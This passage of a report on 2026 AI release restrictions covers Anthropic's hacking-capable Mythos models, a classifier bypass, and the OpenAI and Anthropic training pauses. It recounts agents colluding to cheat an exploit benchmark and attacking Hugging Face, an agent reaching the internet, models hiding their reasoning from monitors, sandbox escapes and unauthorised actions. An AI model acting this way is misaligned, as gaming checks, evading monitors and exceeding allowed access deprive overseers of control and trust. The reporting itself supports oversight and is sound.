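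The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model explained it fully and another came close, but a third classified the code as secure. Fort concluded that no model was best at every security task, and that an expert system for directing models and checking their answers mattered more than any single model.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part by showing the models where to look. Semgrep, another security software company, tested this objection on a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep reported that none of the models it tried found the flaw when given the whole file. When given only the faulty function, they came closer but still did not identify the main problem reliably. Semgrep wrote that a model can find the flaw reliably if someone describes precisely how the flaw works, and that AISLE had done this.

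False alarms were another problem. At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. At that rate, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because a corrected function looks a lot like the faulty one, but someone would still have to check every report.

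Fort acknowledged this and argued that it showed why the surrounding system mattered. AISLE's *System Over Model* then described a simple tool that scanned whole codebases without being told where to look. Using small models, the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE knew about that flaw when it built the tool, but the tool also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

The sceptics therefore had a good case that cheap models could find many flaws with enough expert help, but a weaker case that such models could turn those flaws into attacks. The models Fort tested could discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the main obstacle, and Fort did not test whether their alternatives worked. He also accepted that Mythos stood apart in this kind of inventiveness. Mythos Preview's ability to build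 complete attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it, and Fort's results did not refute that reason.

### Publicity and favoured customers

Some critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering, The Decoder reported. The company had reasons to want attention. In late June it was valued at more than $900 billion, and it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Limiting a model to selected companies also makes it sound impressive, as critics had said of GPT-2.

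A shortage of computing power may also have contributed to the limited release. When Anthropic released a similar model in June, it limited subscribers' use because it expected very high demand. Anthropic might have had difficulty selling Mythos Preview widely in April even if the model had been harmless.

The evidence is consistent with a danger that was real and also good publicity. Software makers had confirmed and fixed some of the flaws, and AISI had independently measured the model's ability. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* mentioned doubts about Anthropic's emphasis on safety but said it was reasonable to offer one version to the public and another to vetted users.

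The objection about who got access is harder to answer. All eleven named partners were American, and ten were large companies. A hospital or a small software firm elsewhere depended on its suppliers being on the list. Fort warned that treating the work as dependent on one restricted model could put an essential defence under a single company's control. OpenAI made a similar complaint, though it had a competing programme to promote.

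The writer Drew Breunig noticed in AISI's results that Mythos Preview kept making progress as AISI let it use more tokens. He argued that if that continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them, so an organisation without access or money would be at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's partial answer was that its partners maintain software that billions of people use, so one repair by Apple or the Linux Foundation can protect people outside the programme. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and let volunteer maintainers apply for access. These measures help people who use common software but do little for an organisation whose custom systems have many vulnerabilities.

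### Fable 5 goes on sale and then disappears

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and at first only Anthropic's existing security partners could use it.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5 to do. If a request appears to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a slight mistake would let a dangerous one through. It said the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

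In more than 1,000 hours of searching, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

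Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the method had made the model identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating one. But Anthropic also said that every other model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. This was an argument about marginal risk, the test that researchers had proposed for open models in 2024.

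The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that around 100 security professionals, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, agreed with Anthropic in an open letter to the government. They wrote that such models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media, and that the Amazon method only allowed people to review code for security problems. Their argument helped the case for Fable 5 but weakened Anthropic's claim in April that its model was exceptional.

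The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. Officials had said they would lift the restrictions once their security concerns were addressed, which explains the decision better than the letter does. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

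Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a method by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon method was.

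### Compared with GPT-2

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger when the lab decided | Convincing fake news stories written by the model in staff tests | Thousands of reported software flaws, some of which their makers had fixed |
| How soon others had something similar | Two students published a near equal after six months | OpenAI released a comparable model within about three weeks; open-weight models were still behind in July |
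| Outside access during the restriction | Four research groups under contract, and a few journalists | More than 50 organisations, and British government testers |
| Time until the lab's public release | Nine months for the full model | Nine weeks for Fable 5, which had strong safeguards |

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than in 2019. In 2019 OpenAI had to guess whether people would use fake text and whether readers would believe it. In 2026 Anthropic could show that a piece of software had a flaw, and the software's maker could confirm it.

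The delay also had a clearer purpose. Software makers could repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found, whereas the Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected in 2019 that nobody could issue a fix for fake news. Each repair that a partner made before attackers found the flaw was a lasting benefit, even if a rival soon released an equally capable model.

Students could no longer build an equivalent model with borrowed computers, but copying had become faster. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. OpenAI was already developing a model of similar ability to Anthropic's, so it did not need to copy one. One lab therefore could not keep such skills scarce for long unless the other leading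 labs also restricted access.

Anthropic gave many more outsiders access to Mythos Preview than OpenAI had with GPT-2, but most received it to protect software, not to check Anthropic's claims. Fort and Semgrep had to test other models on the flaws Anthropic had chosen to publicise. Independent researchers who wanted to measure how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms had no more access to it than academics had had to the full GPT-2.

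The restriction also lasted longer than the nine weeks. Fable 5 did not offer the public the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and in October users still had to qualify for access to them. OpenAI, by contrast, ended its delay in 2019 by publishing the full model's weights.

### Why the restrictions spread

The models' demonstrated hacking ability best explains the restrictions. OpenAI had added safeguards against hacking and started vetting users before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was not simply following a rival. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, leading labs would face the same problem at about the same time, whether or not they felt bound by a norm.

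Demand from security professionals helps to explain why both companies chose vetting. Strict safeguards annoy these customers, who will pay for a model that does security work. Vetting lets a lab sell to them without giving everyone the same abilities. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, for which security teams could apply, and moved its original partners into one of them. Anthropic had already announced in April, a week before OpenAI's post, that professionals would be able to apply for exemptions from its safeguards, so the expansion was not necessarily a concession to OpenAI's criticism.

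Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the first restrictions. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with American officials in April, but there is no sign that they ordered it to hold the model back. By the end of June, the government had shown that it could take a model off the market within hours. This gave any American lab planning a similar release a reason to have its safeguards tested first, whatever it thought of the researchers' arguments.

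Those arguments had little effect on access. Fort did not persuade Anthropic to release Mythos Preview, and the company had planned a public version from the start. The Amazon finding had a much larger effect, but through the government rather than public debate.

No lab is known to have released a model of comparable hacking ability without restrictions that summer. OpenAI came closest among American labs with GPT-5.5, but it kept safeguards on the public version. Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August after a short delay, only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview.

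## August–December 2026: Resignations, paused training and delayed releases

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about which outsiders should get access to their best hacking models. In July, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, delayed models, and lost staff who criticised them in public. Some of these events happened within days of each other, so the table lists incidents, criticism and decisions separately.

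| Date in 2026 | Incident | Criticism | Lab's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents plan and carry out the attack on Hugging Face | | |
| 18 August | | | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| By 1 September | Claude models take unauthorised actions | | Anthropic pauses some training |
| 8 September | | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent reaches the internet | | OpenAI pauses work on its strongest models until 1 October |
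| 28 September | | OpenAI's own researchers have objected to a new model | OpenAI delays the model |
| Early October | | David Robinson leaves OpenAI; Yoshua Bengio urges others to leave | |
| 18 November | | | OpenAI describes its reviews before staff use and before release |
| 24 November | | Axios reports that staff fear their labs' strongest models | |
| 30 November | | | Anthropic announces a training delay, a release pause and a waiting period |

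### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model. The nonprofit METR later sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what had happened.

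According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the trouble began with agents that had received impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal service, and some found they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat.

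The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved a task complete. But they expected the scoring program to check their records and reject any code obtained the wrong way. They were trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

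OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face started on 11 July. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that the shared service had failed on 4 July and that OpenAI began handling this as a security incident the next day.

METR's investigation is much better evidence than a company's account of its own failure, but it was not fully independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said that, except where noted, the cuts did not affect its conclusions. METR also admitted that it considered whether the report might discourage labs from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some drafting decisions and cuts.

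Anthropic disclosed a similar problem within about a week of OpenAI's announcement. Its models had also got into real computer systems during tests, but because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access, not because they had escaped from a closed environment, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains.

### OpenAI stops training twice

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by rewards) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritized safety research in the move.

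OpenAI had another reason for caution because it suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest danger level for hacking in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

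The next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent practising a search task found a gap in the training network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two separate barriers.

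During that pause OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to worries raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. By mid-November Epoch AI had published tests of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

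### Researchers resign and speak out

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and posted his reasons on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in the press. Fortune (2026) reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

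According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon feared that competition between labs, and between the United States and China, could eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks. He did not claim that Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but kept his job. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% but considered current models low-risk. Another Anthropic researcher, Marks, said that concern was greater among more senior employees. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

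These statements are good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believed but weaker evidence that they were right, because an estimate of extinction risk depends on judgement about systems that nobody has built yet. However, the incidents that summer gave outsiders something to check the warnings against, which the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had lacked.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Outsiders rely on those reports to judge OpenAI's models, so his resignation was harder to dismiss than a competitor's complaint.

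On 8 October Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Labs need scarce specialists, so losing staff is one of the few penalties they can't ignore. But ten days earlier, OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers objected. If everyone who would raise such objections left, the lab could release its next model more easily.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also thinks that researchers' choice of employer matters. Bengio wanted safety-minded people out of all frontier labs, but Amodei's method depends on some of them joining one. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that almost every time a few have done so, those companies have become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest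 in attracting recruits.

### The Axios report

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They said each company had unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

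The sources described two technical problems. A model that learns from rewards learns to cheat if cheating raises its score. Researchers had been watching for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the newest models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version.

Some people inside the labs thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for the labs' own use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

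OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many worked on safety or had seen the tests. Still, neither company denied in its published reply that it had much stronger models or that controlling them was hard.

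### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic had paused some training by 1 September, after Claude models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return to their old jobs only after meeting specified security criteria. Later that month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

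Amodei announced stronger measures on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, noted that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to work that included alignment.

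Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause would last until the company had better systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The models it already sold stayed available.

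Under the third measure, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wanted a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

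Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started to train a model, though they can easily see whether it releases one.

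### Safety cases and three stages at OpenAI

OpenAI changed its procedures more than its timetable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that a lab should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. A safety case requires the developer to show why the evidence justifies going ahead, even if no test has found a danger.

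OpenAI admitted that it could not yet write safety cases as rigorously as the aviation or nuclear industries do, and called them an "aspirational north star". The immediate change was therefore a demand for better documentation, which is useful but easier to satisfy.

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

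| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring; a central system that can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and internal systems | Alignment tests before access, filters against misuse, monitoring of all use |
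| Release | Outside users and their systems | More safety tests, a published system card, investigation of suspicious users, and outside testing of the most capable models |

During research, OpenAI relies most on isolation because it doesn't think alignment can yet prevent harm by itself, and because training produces huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. OpenAI has its strongest models look for ways out of the closed environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, reports that the models found weaknesses including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

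OpenAI says the risk changes greatly when staff start using a model, because the model is no longer isolated and can affect the company's own systems. Before then, the company tests whether the model tries to evade security limits and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. It also replays records of employees' programming work to see how the model would act.

OpenAI's staff still decide whether a model passes. An internal safety group may examine the decision and a board committee oversees the process, but no outsider has to agree.

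### Incidents, critics or regulators?

OpenAI's September pause has the clearest cause, because the company stopped training to investigate after a model reached the internet on 20 September. The August pause also had more to do with events than with public criticism. OpenAI has said it tightened its requirements because of the July break-in, and the pause came three weeks before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's own framework would also have required safeguards during Astra's development if the model proved to be Critical.

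OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised objections inside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported the delay before OpenAI explained it publicly. The case is good evidence that a lab's researchers can hold up a release, but little evidence that outside critics can.

Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted Anthropic's November delay, and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". His statement rules out a new incident, but the delay continued work that Anthropic had begun after that summer's incidents, when it paused training and moved engineers to security.

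The dates also weaken the case that some of the critics influenced Anthropic's decision. An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned the delay in the Axios report, so the report did not cause it. Coxon's resignation did not give Anthropic the idea of slowing down either, because by 1 September, a week before he left, the company had said the world would benefit from a coordinated, verifiable way to pace development. Criticism may still have strengthened the case for acting alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been Anthropic's closest allies.

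Anthropic had originally promised in its safety policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 it had substantially revised that policy, arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. By November the danger was easier to see, and Anthropic was less likely to fall behind. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and that Chinese labs seemed to be falling further back.

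Regulators were also putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission started an inquiry that summer and had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company should have foreseen it, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit came too late to explain OpenAI's pauses and did not name Anthropic as the attacker, but the federal inquiry may have influenced both companies.

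Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares rose when Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. A company in that position can present caution as good management, so the delay is a weaker test of a norm than it would be if Anthropic were short of money.

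Incidents therefore explain OpenAI's pauses best. For Anthropic, the summer's incidents, the speed of AI progress, criticism and the federal inquiry all favored caution, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the effect.

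These claims are compatible because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up in a race with its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous systems will exist. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can still find better training methods and test them on smaller models. On Lifland's figures, 42 days without pretraining delay dangerous systems by only about 5% to 7% of that time, or two to three days.

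The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it, because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland estimated that keeping it while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

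Lifland wanted much more: a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to seek an agreement with China. He thought that making the danger very small would take years of slower development, which would require such an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. The two men disagree mainly about how soon researchers will learn to make very capable AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices will make AI turn out well.

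### Limits based on perplexity

Labs that agree to slow down need a way to tell when a model has become too capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which researchers had argued over when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

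Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it is a single number and can register improvements that are hard to see in a single answer. Suppose one model gives each correct next word a typical probability of 10%, and another gives it 12.5%. Their perplexities are 1/0.10 = 10 and 1/0.125 = 8. Over a passage of 100 words, the second model assigns the actual text a probability (0.125/0.10)^100, or about five billion, times higher than the first does. But perplexity doesn't show whether the model has learned chemistry, hacking or better punctuation.

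Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab close to the limit could therefore keep building more capable agents by using more reinforcement learning, the training method that Mills's sources blamed for teaching models to cheat.

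California's law covers models based on a computing threshold of 10^26 training operations, but Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic now both say labs should pace development, but they have not agreed on what to measure.

### Models that stay inside the lab

Most release norms take effect when a model reaches the public. A lab publishes a system card at launch, opens access in steps, and restricts what customers can do. These measures would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

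Outsiders also find it harder to criticise a model they haven't heard of. They can't notice that a secret model lacks a model card, as anyone could with Grok 4 in 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and producing data, and that the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without such disclosures, the public depends on leaks and resignations to learn about unreleased models.

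OpenAI's written rules have a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where they might get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so OpenAI could use a model at the lower High level internally before finishing the safeguards required for release.

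Norms that cover only release can make matters worse. If launching a model brings tests, publicity and possible lawsuits, a lab has a reason to keep its best model for itself. It can still use that model to write code and design the next one, while outside researchers cannot examine it. Anthropic's pause on general releases has this drawback, since its staff may use a new model for capabilities research after 14 days even if the public never gets it.

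The new practices partly cover this period. OpenAI reviews a model before staff can use it outside isolation, and Anthropic's 14-day wait limits one kind of internal use. Each company enforces its own rules. Amodei has proposed that the law require a risk assessment whenever a lab starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. He has also proposed that outside evaluators work inside labs with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could check whether a lab had really delayed a training run, which nobody can tell from its releases.
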